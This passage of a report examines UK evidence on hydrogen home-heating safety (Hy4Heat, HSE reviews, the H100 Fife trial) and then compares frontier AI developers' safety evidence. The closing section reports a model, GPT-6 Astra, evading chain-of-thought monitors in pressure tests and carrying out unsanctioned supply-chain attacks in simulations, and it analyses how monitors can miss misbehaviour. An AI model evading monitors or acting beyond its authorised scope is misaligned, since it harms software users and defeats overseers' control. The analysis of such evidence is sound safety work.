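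The accident record is most useful for the first step. A householder can drill through a pipe by accident whatever gas is in it, so hydrogen should not change how often that happens. For the later steps, the analyst also needs hydrogen's physical properties and new experiments.

### How the two gases differ

Natural gas is mostly methane, so researchers often use pure methane in its place. Hy4Heat's *Safety Assessment* describes the main differences between hydrogen and natural gas. The engineering firm Arup summarised it in 2021 for a government programme on hydrogen in buildings.

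| Property | Hydrogen compared with methane | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Up to about three times the volume through the same hole | Higher, though the leaked gas carries slightly less energy |
| Density | About one-eighth | Lower, because the gas rises and disperses faster |
| Mixtures with air that burn | 4% to 75% hydrogen, against 5% to 15% methane | Higher |
| Energy needed for ignition | Less, especially between 10% and 50% hydrogen | Higher |
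| Burning speed | About eight times | Higher, because pressure can build up faster |
| Carbon monoxide from poor burning | None, because hydrogen contains no carbon | Lower |

Hydrogen's wide flammable range matters most for large leaks. Nearly three times as much hydrogen escapes, but it disperses faster, so its concentration in a room is usually only 1.3 to 1.8 times that of natural gas. Suppose a broken pipe would raise the methane concentration in a kitchen to 16%, which is too rich to burn until air dilutes it. The same break would produce 21% to 29% hydrogen, and hydrogen ignites most easily at about 29%.

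Switching to hydrogen would also end carbon monoxide poisoning from gas appliances. Hy4Heat counted only fires and explosions in its comparison, so its figures understate the case for hydrogen.

Two other concerns turned out to be minor. The National Physical Laboratory found that the odorant used in natural gas works equally well in hydrogen. Hydrogen flames are harder to see, but DNV concluded that they are visible enough indoors without added colouring.

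### Testing each step

Hy4Heat had pipe fittings damaged in the ways that gas fitters commonly find, then compared how much hydrogen and methane leaked from them. Any fitting that was gas-tight with methane was also gas-tight with hydrogen. By volume, loose or damaged fittings leaked about 1.2 times as much hydrogen as methane, and holes made by drills or nails leaked about 2.8 times as much. Hy4Heat concluded that a trial could use the same indoor pipework materials as natural gas.

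To study how gas builds up indoors, researchers released hydrogen and natural gas in a row of purpose-built houses at Spadeadam. They ran 73 tests in kitchen cupboards and a meter box, and 102 in a boiler cupboard and a basement, with holes up to 15 mm wide. The houses were more airtight than most British homes, so gas accumulated more easily. Further tests showed that a ceiling vent lowered the peak hydrogen concentration in the kitchen, but some of the smaller vents seemed to raise it in the basement. Hy4Heat could not explain this well enough to recommend hydrogen in basements.

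DNV studied ignition by running household electrical items in a chamber for ten minutes at a time while increasing the concentration of gas. Most tests ignited neither hydrogen nor methane, but some hair dryers, toasters, vacuum cleaners, tumble dryers and irons ignited only hydrogen. Hy4Heat pointed out that nearly all of these need somebody present, who would probably smell the leak. That is only partly reassuring, because people leave tumble dryers running unattended, and anyone holding a hair dryer when it ignites the gas would be right next to the ignition.

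Hy4Heat then reviewed earlier explosion experiments. In conditions like those in a home, 10% methane and 15% to 20% hydrogen caused comparable damage. Explosions became steadily more severe as the hydrogen concentration rose from there to about 40%. None of the house-like tests produced a general detonation, in which the flame travels faster than sound, unless the experimenters used a chemical detonator. The Courier reported that tests commissioned by the gas network company SGN in 2018 showed that, without extra safeguards, an ignited build-up of hydrogen could do more damage and injure more people than methane.

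HSE recorded 62 gas incidents with injuries in the four years to March 2020, too few to estimate reliably how often each kind of leak leads to an explosion. Hy4Heat therefore surveyed the workers who respond to reported leaks and collected 900 useful records of where and why gas had escaped. It still had to base many of its assumptions on engineering judgement.

### The predicted injuries

Hy4Heat applied its calculation to all of Great Britain, assuming that every leak happened in a small terraced house. It modelled explosions in a closed kitchen and across an open-plan ground floor. "Injuries" here means deaths and major injuries together.

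| Explosion | People injured in each | Natural gas, explosions a year | Hydrogen, explosions a year | Hydrogen with two valves, explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, weak | 0.35 | 3.5 | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| Kitchen, strong | 2.0 for natural gas, 2.3 for hydrogen | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen, most violent | 7.4 | None | 2.8 | 0.05 |
| Ground floor, weak | 0.9 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Ground floor, strong | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
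| Ground floor, most violent | 9.4 | None | 2.0 | 0.03 |
| **Total explosions a year** | | **9** | **39** | **26** |
| **Total injuries a year** | | **17** | **65** | **16** |

Without extra protection, hydrogen would cause about four times as many explosions and injuries as natural gas. The model predicts the most violent explosions only for hydrogen, where they account for about 5 of the 39 explosions but 39 of the 65 injuries. Newspapers focused on the figures without extra protection, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected in *Headlines exaggerate danger of hydrogen boilers*. Hy4Heat expected the actual risks to be lower than it had calculated.

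Hy4Heat's comparison probably overstates the risk of hydrogen relative to natural gas. Where Hy4Heat had to rely on judgement, it used worst-case estimates for hydrogen and cautious best estimates for natural gas. It assumed that a cloud with more than 15% natural gas would never ignite, even though air could later dilute the cloud enough to burn. Its explosion model could also predict pressures above 1,000 millibars, even though nearly all British houses would fail below 200 millibars and let the pressure escape.

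Hy4Heat used the same model for both gases and argued that exaggerated pressures therefore did not affect the comparison. That is true only if the error changes both totals in the same proportion, as an error in the number of drilled pipes might. But the model probably exaggerates pressures most for the most violent explosions, which cause the majority of injuries from hydrogen and none of those from natural gas. Unprotected hydrogen may therefore be less dangerous, relative to natural gas, than the table suggests.

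The calculation also overestimates injuries from natural gas. It predicts 17 a year, whereas HSE's records suggest about 12 from the same kinds of accident. Hy4Heat sensibly asked readers to treat the figures as relative, but a network operator will need absolute figures if it later has to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

### What the two valves do

An excess flow valve shuts off the supply when gas flows too fast, such as when a pipe breaks. Hy4Heat proposed two for each home. One is a mechanical valve, either in the service pipe that brings gas from the street or just after the emergency control valve, where the network ends. The other is part of the smart meter. Both would close at 20 cubic metres an hour, which is enough for a large boiler, a gas fire and a hob running together.

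In the model, the valves prevent nearly all of the most violent explosions and reduce injuries to 16 a year. Hydrogen would still cause nearly three times as many explosions as natural gas, but 25 of the 26 would be weak.

With the valves installed, doubts about the explosion model matter much less, because the most violent explosions cause only about 0.6 injuries a year. The result depends mainly on whether the valves work. Hy4Heat assumed they would never fail from a shared cause because they are different types. If both failed together in about 1 in 60 of the leaks where they were needed, the predicted injuries would rise from 16 to 17, and hydrogen would lose its small advantage over natural gas. Installers who misunderstood the same instruction could repeat a mistake throughout a street, much as maintenance workers could across a set of squib valves.

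The valves also can't detect a leak below their setting. Hy4Heat's model kitchen holds about 29 cubic metres of air. If the kitchen had no ventilation and the gas mixed evenly, a leak of just under 20 cubic metres an hour would raise the hydrogen concentration to 4%, the lowest that burns, in about three and a half minutes. It would reach 14%, the level at which strong explosions begin in the model, after about 13 minutes.

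Ventilation has to deal with these smaller leaks. Hy4Heat recommended a permanently open vent near the ceiling, equivalent to a hole 10 cm square, in every room with a gas appliance or a lot of pipework. It acknowledged that medium-sized leaks in small, badly ventilated rooms might still be more dangerous with hydrogen. The risk to some households could therefore rise even with a national total of 16 injuries.

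### What HSE accepted in 2021

HSE's specialists in fire, explosions and risk spent about a year challenging Hy4Heat's evidence. They had no formally agreed process for the review, and the usual criteria for gas networks did not suit a study of what happens inside homes. HSE's memo *Hy4Heat* (May 2021) records that Hy4Heat had answered every challenge satisfactorily. HSE concluded that the risks from hydrogen were no greater than those from natural gas, but only in a limited range of homes and with all the extra safety measures in place.

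The homes had to be masonry buildings of up to two storeys, though they could also have a loft conversion, or a cellar with no gas pipework or appliances. Small shops and restaurants could qualify if they resembled homes. Hy4Heat had not assessed blocks of flats, prefabricated buildings or buildings with mechanical ventilation. Each home would need an individual check, new appliances certified for hydrogen, and a leak test of its pipes. The meter should normally be outside.

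HSE's conclusion also covered only the gas system beyond the emergency control valve. Each trial would need separate evidence on emergency arrangements, gas quality, leaks from the mains, and switching from one gas to the other.

HSE recommended sending the government a "letter of assistance" confirming that the evidence was an adequate basis for designing and managing trials. *Evaluation of Hy4Heat*, a government review of the programme, reports that several contractors and other participants considered this letter one of its most important achievements. However, HSE had accepted the evidence only for trials in ordinary houses, not for converting the national network.

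The law also had a gap, because the regulations that require a safety case for a gas network apply only if the gas is mainly methane. A network carrying pure hydrogen would not need one. The general duties of the 1974 Act still applied, and HSE expected a trial operator to provide much the same information. But HSE had no legal duty to accept or reject the document, so there was no hold point like the one a natural gas network must pass. HSE later consulted on this in *Future Hydrogen Regulatory Framework*, where its provisional view was that ministers could extend the existing gas regulations to pure hydrogen.

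### The evidence for a national conversion

A trial can avoid difficult buildings, but a national conversion would have to include most of them. The gas industry therefore submitted much more evidence to HSE. In March 2026, the H2 Knowledge Centre, an online library run by the Institution of Gas Engineers & Managers, published many of the reports.

DNV's national quantified risk assessment (QRA) extends the comparison to the network outside the home, including the governors that reduce gas pressure before it reaches houses. DNV revised how the model predicts gas movement and explosions inside buildings. It also tested how sensitive the results were to various inputs, and compared the predictions for natural gas with operating experience. A model that could not reproduce natural gas accidents would have little credibility for hydrogen. But the check against operating experience can't test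 the parts of the model that matter only for hydrogen, such as the explosion of a cloud containing 30% gas.

The gas networks' H21 programme examined whether the existing network could carry hydrogen, including the leaks from mains and service pipes that Hy4Heat had left for it to study. One H21 report deals with ignition during work on the network. Good practice for natural gas may not carry over here, because a procedure that keeps sparks too weak to ignite natural gas may still allow sparks that ignite hydrogen.

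Purging, which means replacing one gas in a pipe with another, is another such case. If the new gas flows too slowly, the lighter gas can slide over the heavier one and leave a long stretch of mixed gas. Engineers normally use standard formulas to choose a speed that prevents this, but they had difficulty meeting the usual criteria. Researchers therefore ran 32 sets of tests to find the minimum speed, according to the H2 Knowledge Centre.

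Hydrogen also has to flow faster to deliver the same energy, and a faster flow might carry more dust and sand out of old mains. A study in the H2 Knowledge Centre found that most particles already move when the gas flows at 20 metres per second, the standard maximum speed for unfiltered natural gas. It concluded that hydrogen at 70 metres per second should not carry more of them, and that the precautions for natural gas should still work. The particles would hit harder, though, because a grain at 70 metres per second has about 12 times the energy of the same grain at 20. Whether they would wear away bends and valves is a separate question.

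Other research looked at how gas spreads inside occupied buildings. Researchers released helium in domestic properties because it is light like hydrogen but doesn't burn, according to the H2 Knowledge Centre. Helium is about twice as dense as hydrogen, so analysts have to correct for the difference.

The *End User Safety Evidence Research Programme* refined Hy4Heat's ventilation requirements and studied where to put hydrogen detectors. It also ran focus groups and a national survey on how people behave around gas and which safety measures they would accept. This filled a gap in Hy4Heat, which had assumed that people would behave as they do with natural gas. The researchers used the answers to update the risk model and proposed choosing safety measures for each home individually. For example, a detector might replace a vent that a household would not accept, if the two give similar protection.

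The gas networks surveyed blocks of flats to understand the safety, cost and practicality of conversion. The results for terraced houses can't be applied directly to flats, because gas may travel up a shared shaft and an explosion in one flat can hurt people in many others. In 1968, a gas explosion in a single flat brought down one corner of Ronan Point, a 22-storey tower in London, and killed four people.

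The industry's National Hydrogen Safety Assessment says that a network operator could keep using the same pipe system, provided it assesses the differences between the gases and changes equipment or operations where necessary. In its evidence, the industry put the risk from pipes inside homes at the lower end of the broadly acceptable region and treated existing controls as adequate. It expected the risk to stay there after conversion to hydrogen if workers took suitable precautions in each property.

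To review all this, HSE set up groups of policy, regulatory and scientific staff, each covering a subject such as risk calculations, materials or operating procedures. It completed the review in March 2026 and submitted its assessment to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (HSE, 2026).

HSE is also still examining the models behind its planning advice. In October 2026, a minister told MPs that HSE's main research for this work, which covers a range of hydrogen uses, would continue into the 2027/28 financial year. The minister said the results would show whether the models need to change or HSE needs to do more research (UK Parliament, *Hydrogen*, 2026).

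### Why equal risk does not settle ALARP

Hy4Heat's goal was for hydrogen to be no more dangerous than natural gas. HSE told the gas networks to use its framework for existing major hazards, which centres on keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A network could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

Suppose hydrogen replaced natural gas in every home that now uses it. Britain has nearly 30 million homes, and about 85% use natural gas for heating, according to the government's overview, *Hydrogen heating* (2024). That is about 25 million homes. If Hy4Heat's figures are right, the two excess flow valves would prevent 49 injuries a year. Counting every injury as a death, which exaggerates the benefit, preventing them would be worth about £111 million a year at HSE's current value of a life. Over 20 years, without discounting, that is about £89 per home. John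 Locke suggested a disproportion factor of two for low risks to the public. With that factor, a network operator would have to install the valves if the pair cost up to about £180.

If the pair cost £300, the network could use the same calculation to justify leaving them out. Hydrogen would then cause 65 injuries a year, nearly four times as many as natural gas, and the network could still argue that the risk was ALARP. An average person's chance of death or major injury would be about 1 in 920,000 a year, close to the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. An inspector would have strong grounds to object to a case based on cost-benefit analysis alone. The inspector could cite HSE's expectation that a new plant be no riskier than the best existing practice, although the law does not require the new technology to be as safe as the old one.

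Matching the risk of natural gas is not enough, either. Suppose the network installs both valves and reduces injuries to 16 a year, slightly fewer than with natural gas by Hy4Heat's measure. Hy4Heat suggested that the valve in the smart meter could have a lower setting in homes that need less gas. If lower settings prevented another four injuries a year, the same method would give a benefit of about £7 per home over 20 years, and the network would have to spend up to about £14. A fitter already installing the meter could probably change the setting for less than that, so the network would have to do it.

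The comparison also depends on how safe the existing system is. Hy4Heat compared hydrogen supplies fitted with two new valves against natural gas supplies without them. It also reported that about 40% of current fires and explosions beyond the emergency control valve happen because appliances, particularly hobs, lack a device that stops the gas when the flame goes out. All new gas appliances have this device, but Hy4Heat gave hydrogen no credit for it. If the industry replaced the old hobs and installed excess flow valves on natural gas supplies, natural gas would become safer. Hydrogen would then have to be safer to match it, even though the measures that are reasonably practicable in a hydrogen home would not have changed.

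The public can still reasonably ask that hydrogen be as safe as natural gas. Most households would not have chosen hydrogen for themselves, and they are entitled to know whether it is more dangerous than what they have now. A single national total is too crude for this, because a family with a small, airtight kitchen needs to know the risk in its own kitchen. The ALARP duty covers the risk to that family as well.

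Some of the measures also depend on people who do not work for the gas network. The network's responsibility for the pipes normally ends at the emergency control valve, and the pipework beyond it belongs to the building's owner. A resident who feels a draught may tape over the vent that keeps hydrogen from building up. The network could install a valve that works without any action by the resident, add a detector or inspect the vent every year, but tests in empty houses cannot show how many vents people will block.

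## Moving from test sites to occupied homes

Finding out how many householders block their vents requires supplying hydrogen to occupied homes. The gas network company SGN plans to do this in about 300 homes in Buckhaven and Denbeath, on the Fife coast in Scotland. The trial, called H100 Fife, is a form of staged exposure. A few hundred households go first, and the government was to use the results when deciding about everyone else. By December 2026, SGN had not connected any of the homes.

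### How the trial works

A nearby offshore wind turbine will power an electrolyser, a machine that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Six tanks will store enough hydrogen for the coldest weather. The hydrogen will reach the homes through 8.4 km of new pipe, which SGN has laid beside the existing natural gas network.

Households choose whether to join. Graham (2023), of SGN, explained that those that decline stay on natural gas, while those that join get a free hydrogen boiler, free appliances and £1,000. By November 2023, about 40% of the available properties had registered, according to slides in the Energy Networks Association's *From trials to triumph* (2023).

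The second network makes the trial voluntary, and a household could probably go back to natural gas if something went wrong. But it also means the trial doesn't test the hardest part of a national conversion. An operator converting a whole town would have to reuse old mains, clear the natural gas out of them and switch over every home on a street at once, including those of people who object.

SGN's *Safety in homes* describes the main safeguards. Every home will have excess flow valves, the meter box will be outside, and the hydrogen will smell like natural gas. Hydrogen-trained engineers will inspect the homes regularly, and SGN may add ventilation where a survey finds a home needs it. SGN says the valves keep the flow below the amount that could cause a dangerous build-up. This claim is too strong for a badly ventilated kitchen, where a leak too small to close the valve could produce a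 flammable mixture within minutes.

Of roughly the first 200 homes surveyed, 6 were unsuitable, and SGN concluded that 97% could convert. If 3% of the 25 million or so British homes heated by gas were unsuitable, about 750,000 could not convert, though 200 homes in one small area are a poor guide to the country's tower blocks. The surveyors found some timber-framed buildings, which HSE's 2021 conclusion about masonry houses does not cover.

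### The evidence and the delays

SGN had to convince HSE that it could run the trial safely. It wrote a "Safety Dossier" in three parts, on making and storing the hydrogen, distributing it, and using it in homes. In October 2025, SGN announced that HSE had assessed the dossier and sent SGN a letter of assistance (*Pioneering H100 Fife project passes major milestones*, 2025).

SGN had expected to submit its complete case in the first half of 2024. Energy Voice reported that in early 2025 HSE told Tom Baxter, a chemical engineer who opposes the trial, that it had still not received one, although SGN had already finished the pipe network. Laying the pipes early endangered nobody, because they contained no hydrogen, but it put SGN's money at risk, since an objection from HSE could have forced the company to dig some of them up.

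The starting date has moved several times. In March 2023, SGN planned to begin in 2024. It later changed the date to autumn 2025, and when the letter of assistance arrived, it expected to connect the first homes early in 2026. SGN's *H100 Fife*, as it stood in December 2026, gives "later in 2027" for the first connections. The production site is complete and has power for its control systems, but SGN is still testing it and has not started making hydrogen.

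SGN attributes the latest delay to the complexity of getting the site to work. HSE's review can't be the cause, because SGN had the letter more than a year earlier. The delay may create safety work, because if SGN changes the equipment during testing, it will have to check that the dossier still describes what it has built. It may also have to revise its 2023 offer to residents, which included free servicing only until 2027.

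### What 600 home-years can show

Three hundred homes supplied for two years amount to 600 home-years. Hy4Heat predicted that, with two valves in each home, there would be 26 explosions a year across the country, or about one per million homes. The table applies that rate to H100 Fife and to two larger trials the government once planned. The town pilot's size is an assumption, because the plan referred only to several thousand households.

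| Two-year trial | Homes | Home-years | Chance of at least one explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 Fife | 300 | 600 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Village | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 240 |
| Town | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

H100 Fife would have a 94% chance of ending without an explosion even if hydrogen were a hundred times more dangerous than Hy4Heat predicted. By the formula for failure-free tests, 600 home-years without an explosion would show with 95% confidence only that there is less than one explosion a year per 200 homes. Across Britain, that rate would mean about 125,000 explosions a year. To confirm Hy4Heat's figure directly, SGN would have to supply its 300 homes for about 9,600 years without an explosion.

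Other countries' trials add few home-years to the total. *Hydrogen heating* reports that at the end of 2024 the Netherlands was running three small trials and Germany was running one. Even ten trials the size of Fife's would provide only 6,000 home-years.

The trial can measure things that happen often. If inspectors found blocked vents in 30 of the 300 homes, the true share among similar households would probably be between 7% and 14%, which is precise enough to use in a risk model. Leaks are harder to measure. If 1 home in 50 reported a leak each year, SGN would expect 12 reports during the trial, but 12 reports would be consistent with a true average from about 6 to 21.

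SGN could also test the valves rather than wait for leaks. In Hy4Heat's model, hydrogen is as safe as natural gas only if both valves fail together in at most about 1 in 60 of the leaks where they are needed. If engineers tested both valves in all 300 homes and at least one closed in every home, SGN could claim with 95% confidence that the pair fails together less than 1 time in 100. The claim would be weaker if the same few people had installed all the valves, because the 300 tests would not be independent.

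A trial in occupied homes also tests people and procedures. It shows whether residents report the smell of gas and whether call handlers send the right team. An engineer who has fitted 50 hydrogen boilers may have found a mistake in the instructions that nobody noticed in a laboratory. SGN plans to connect homes on a rolling basis, so it could correct such a mistake in the first few homes before connecting the rest.

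But the trial will have far more supervision than a national network could. SGN had trained more than 70 engineers by October 2025, about one for every four homes. The residents are also volunteers, and those who know an inspector is coming may uncover a vent they had taped over. Baxter worries that a safe trial would encourage a wider conversion without the same supervision. SGN could partly address this by having engineers visit some homes less often towards the end of the trial and checking whether vents and appliances stay in good order.

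HSE finished assessing the evidence for a national conversion in March 2026, before anyone in Fife had used hydrogen at home. According to the H2 Knowledge Centre, the gas networks had to submit that evidence by September 2024, so the Fife trial could have contributed little even if it had begun on its original schedule.

### What HSE can and cannot do

A pure hydrogen network falls outside the Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996, which require safety cases only for networks that carry mainly methane. Other regulations cover parts of the system, as HSE set out in 2023.

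| Regulations | Subject | Application to pure hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996 | Safety cases for gas networks | None |
| Gas Safety (Installation and Use) Regulations 1998 | Pipes and appliances inside buildings | Homes, but not other premises |
| Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996 | Pipelines | General duties for all, extra duties above 8 bar absolute |
| Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 | Sites that store dangerous substances | From 5 tonnes, with further duties from 50 tonnes |

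HSE therefore reviewed SGN's dossier by agreement, using a process copied from the one for natural gas. It has no power to approve or authorise a hydrogen trial. It gives its conclusions in a letter to SGN, the energy regulator Ofgem and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, who are all supposed to consider the letter before the trial begins.

HSE can still enforce the 1974 Act. Its inspectors can serve a prohibition notice to stop an activity they believe involves, or will involve, a risk of serious injury. But a hydrogen operator can start unless HSE finds grounds to stop it, whereas a natural gas operator has to wait for HSE to accept its case.

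The difference probably matters little in Fife. Ofgem awarded the project £18 million and the Scottish Government gave £6.9 million, and neither would want to be seen paying for a trial that HSE considered unsafe. A company using its own money would be under less pressure to wait for a letter.

HSE ran its *Call for Evidence on 100% Hydrogen Heating* from September to October 2023 to ask how the rules should change. One option was to add hydrogen to the definition of gas. Another was to review hydrogen safety cases more often than every three years, the interval for natural gas, until the technology is well established. A two-year trial would end before its first three-yearly review. HSE also suggested extending the rules on installation to hydrogen in shops, offices and other non-domestic buildings.

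These were ideas for discussion, and HSE planned to give ministers its final advice in March 2025. It did not intend to start changing the regulations until the government had decided what role hydrogen should play in heating. By waiting, HSE avoids writing rules for a network that may never be built, but it also means that the first households will use hydrogen under the informal arrangement.

### Why the village trials did not happen

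The government had planned to follow the Fife neighbourhood with a village of up to 2,000 homes, and then possibly a town before the end of the decade. Whitby, a district of Ellesmere Port in Cheshire, and Redcar, on the Teesside coast, competed to be the village. Unlike the residents in Fife, people there would have had to give up natural gas and either accept hydrogen or switch to electric heating.

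Ministers dropped Whitby in July 2023 because it lacked strong local support. They dropped Redcar that December, saying that its main source of hydrogen would not be available. Energy Voice attributes both cancellations to safety fears, and reports that residents objected to being used as "lab rats". Fear of explosions did feed the opposition in Whitby. People protested in Redcar too, so the shortage of hydrogen may have spared ministers a harder argument about consent. The government did not cite an HSE finding that either trial would be unsafe.

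Consent and safety are separate questions, even when the same people raise both. Even if HSE were satisfied that the risk was ALARP, a resident could reasonably refuse to be among the first to take it. More safety evidence might have persuaded some people in Whitby, but it would not have given them the choice that people in Fife have. Redcar lacked a supply of hydrogen, which better consent would not have fixed.

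New Power's *Government scraps hydrogen town pilot plan* reported that in May 2024 the government also put off the town pilot until after it had decided on hydrogen's role in heating. The National Audit Office's *Decarbonising home heating* (2024) noted that ministers had abandoned a trial meant to provide evidence for that decision. Fife can't provide the evidence the village trial would have, because only the village trial would have converted existing gas mains with people living along them.

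### The explosion tests that SGN withheld

In 2018, SGN paid the testing company Kiwa to fill shipping containers, fitted out like kitchens, with hydrogen or natural gas and ignite the gas. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, asked for the results under environmental information law. SGN refused, as Dobson (2023) reported in *Hydrogen trial fears loss of funding if explosion testing results published*. Hy4Heat had already published some of the data, but not the videos, detailed measurements or main conclusions.

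SGN argued that releasing the material without its wider context could "unnecessarily damage participation", lose the project its public funding and threaten its survival. It added that cancelling the trial would affect the country's climate strategy, because the government was relying on the results. It also declined to tell The Ferret whether it would fit the valves and vents that Hy4Heat had recommended.

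The concern about context had some basis, because the containers had none of the safeguards planned for Fife, and newspapers had already reported Hy4Heat's figures for unprotected hydrogen as though they applied to protected homes. But SGN could have published the tests with an explanation. Withholding them was especially hard to justify in a trial that depends on volunteers, because households can't give informed consent if the company hides evidence that might lead them to refuse. Baxter pointed out that the area is among the most deprived in Scotland, where £1,000 may be difficult to turn down.

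Both sides had interests in the outcome. SGN owns pipes that could become worthless if the country heats its homes with electricity. A project of the European Climate Foundation, which supports action on climate change, partly funded The Ferret's investigation.

An information commissioner ordered disclosure of the report in December 2023, and SGN then released it and a video. The results broadly matched what Hy4Heat had already found about unprotected hydrogen. The project continued, so SGN had overestimated the danger of publishing them. The disclosure was still needed even though HSE later reviewed the dossier, because HSE judges whether SGN controls the risk and residents decide whether to take it.

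### The government's position at the end of 2026

The previous government promised to decide in 2026 whether hydrogen should heat homes. Its successor planned to consult on the question in 2025. Out-Law reported that the government, in its Warm Homes Plan of January 2026, instead promised a further consultation "in due course" and called hydrogen unproven for home heating, so "a role would come later and likely be limited". The government expects most homes to switch to heat pumps or heat networks, which pipe hot water to many buildings from a shared source.

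In June 2026, a minister said the government would publish a renewed Hydrogen Strategy as soon as possible that year (UK Parliament). As of late November, the government had not approved converting any local gas network to pure hydrogen (Joule Post, *Your Hydrogen-Ready Boiler Still Burns Gas Today and May Never Switch*, 2026). If ministers decide before 2028, they will have little or no evidence from occupied homes in Fife.

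Planners are also waiting for HSE to revise its hydrogen models, because the research will run into 2027/28. According to UK Parliament records, an MP asked in October 2026 when planners would get the revised models, and the minister gave no date. A council considering new houses beside a hydrogen pipeline may therefore have to rely on the current models for some time.

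## What frontier AI developers now offer as evidence

SGN sent HSE its hydrogen dossier although no regulation required one. British law doesn't require frontier AI companies to publish their safety evidence either. They do so anyway, but Britain has no equivalent of HSE for AI to read the evidence and, if necessary, stop them.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new AI model, describing how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model on general release. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, the risk that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits, so Anthropic could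 build on the earlier judgement.

ONR saves work in a similar way when a developer copies an accepted reactor, but a comparison carries over any mistake in the first assessment. Three weeks after publishing the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

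That rating comes from a Risk Report, a second kind of document, which Anthropic has published since February 2026. Risk Reports assess the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's AI systems, given what they can do and what precautions Anthropic has taken. When it piloted the format with a report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic explained that it chose the name because it was not claiming to have achieved a predetermined level of risk, which is the kind of claim a British safety case has to make.

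Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers an internal system called "Model 2". The system appears to be more powerful than anything Anthropic has released, and the company does not plan to release it. Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to measure how much more they could do.

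Anthropic also had to correct its February report. For eleven months it had run about 400,000 exchanges a day with contractors without the filters meant to catch requests about biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had rated the risk without noticing the gap and has since revised the February rating for the worse, though the gap doesn't mean that any contractor wanted a weapon. Testing the complete system where it is used, as ONR requires for reactor software, might have revealed the missing filters much sooner.

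Outsiders have checked only some of this evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic then planned to change the section, so METR wrote an updated review and promised another if the published changes materially affected its opinion. Reactor designers freeze their designs during GDA to avoid this kind of mismatch between the reviewed and final versions.

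In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has rules on choosing reviewers and giving them access. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust did not request a review of the August report.

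### What OpenAI claims for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It is the first OpenAI model to reach the cybersecurity risk level the company calls Critical. Most of OpenAI's other claims compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

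| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Astra is harder to "jailbreak", or trick into breaking its rules | Attacks by internal and external testers, and repeats of attacks that worked before | Attacks that people invent after release |
| Astra is better aligned | About half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | How much misbehaviour received no flag |
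| Astra is harder to monitor | Tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors | Whether the model would do so without being pushed |

The second and third rows affect each other. OpenAI's monitors read the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes out before it answers, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write anything incriminating there. If a monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, half as many flags for Astra would mean three-quarters as much serious misbehaviour. That would be a reduction of a quarter, not a half.

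Some evidence points the other way. Forkast, a technology and finance news outlet, reports that monitoring only a model's actions works better on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. But even an accurate comparison of misbehaviour rates doesn't give the total risk, which also depends on how much each model is used. If customers gave Astra three times as much work as Sol, half the rate of misbehaviour would still produce 50% more incidents.

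The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, announced on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install. OpenAI, by contrast, had claimed that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings can be true, because a model can behave differently in office coding tasks and in simulated hacking. In a safety case, OpenAI would have to explain which kind of task better represents how customers will use the model.

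On the same day, OpenAI proposed asking for evidence earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) would require structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

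Under OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training, several senior managers would review each document and any one of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines do not cover use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

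By November, OpenAI had filled some of that gap. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. These reviews are hold points, but unlike ONR's, they are controlled by the company that wants to proceed, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

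### How to build a safety case for a model

Safety cases, an idea borrowed from older industries, took hold in AI in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments by the developer's claim: that the model cannot cause the harm, that controls would stop it, that the model can be trusted, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for the model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In November 2024, AISI published a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model cannot mount cyberattacks.

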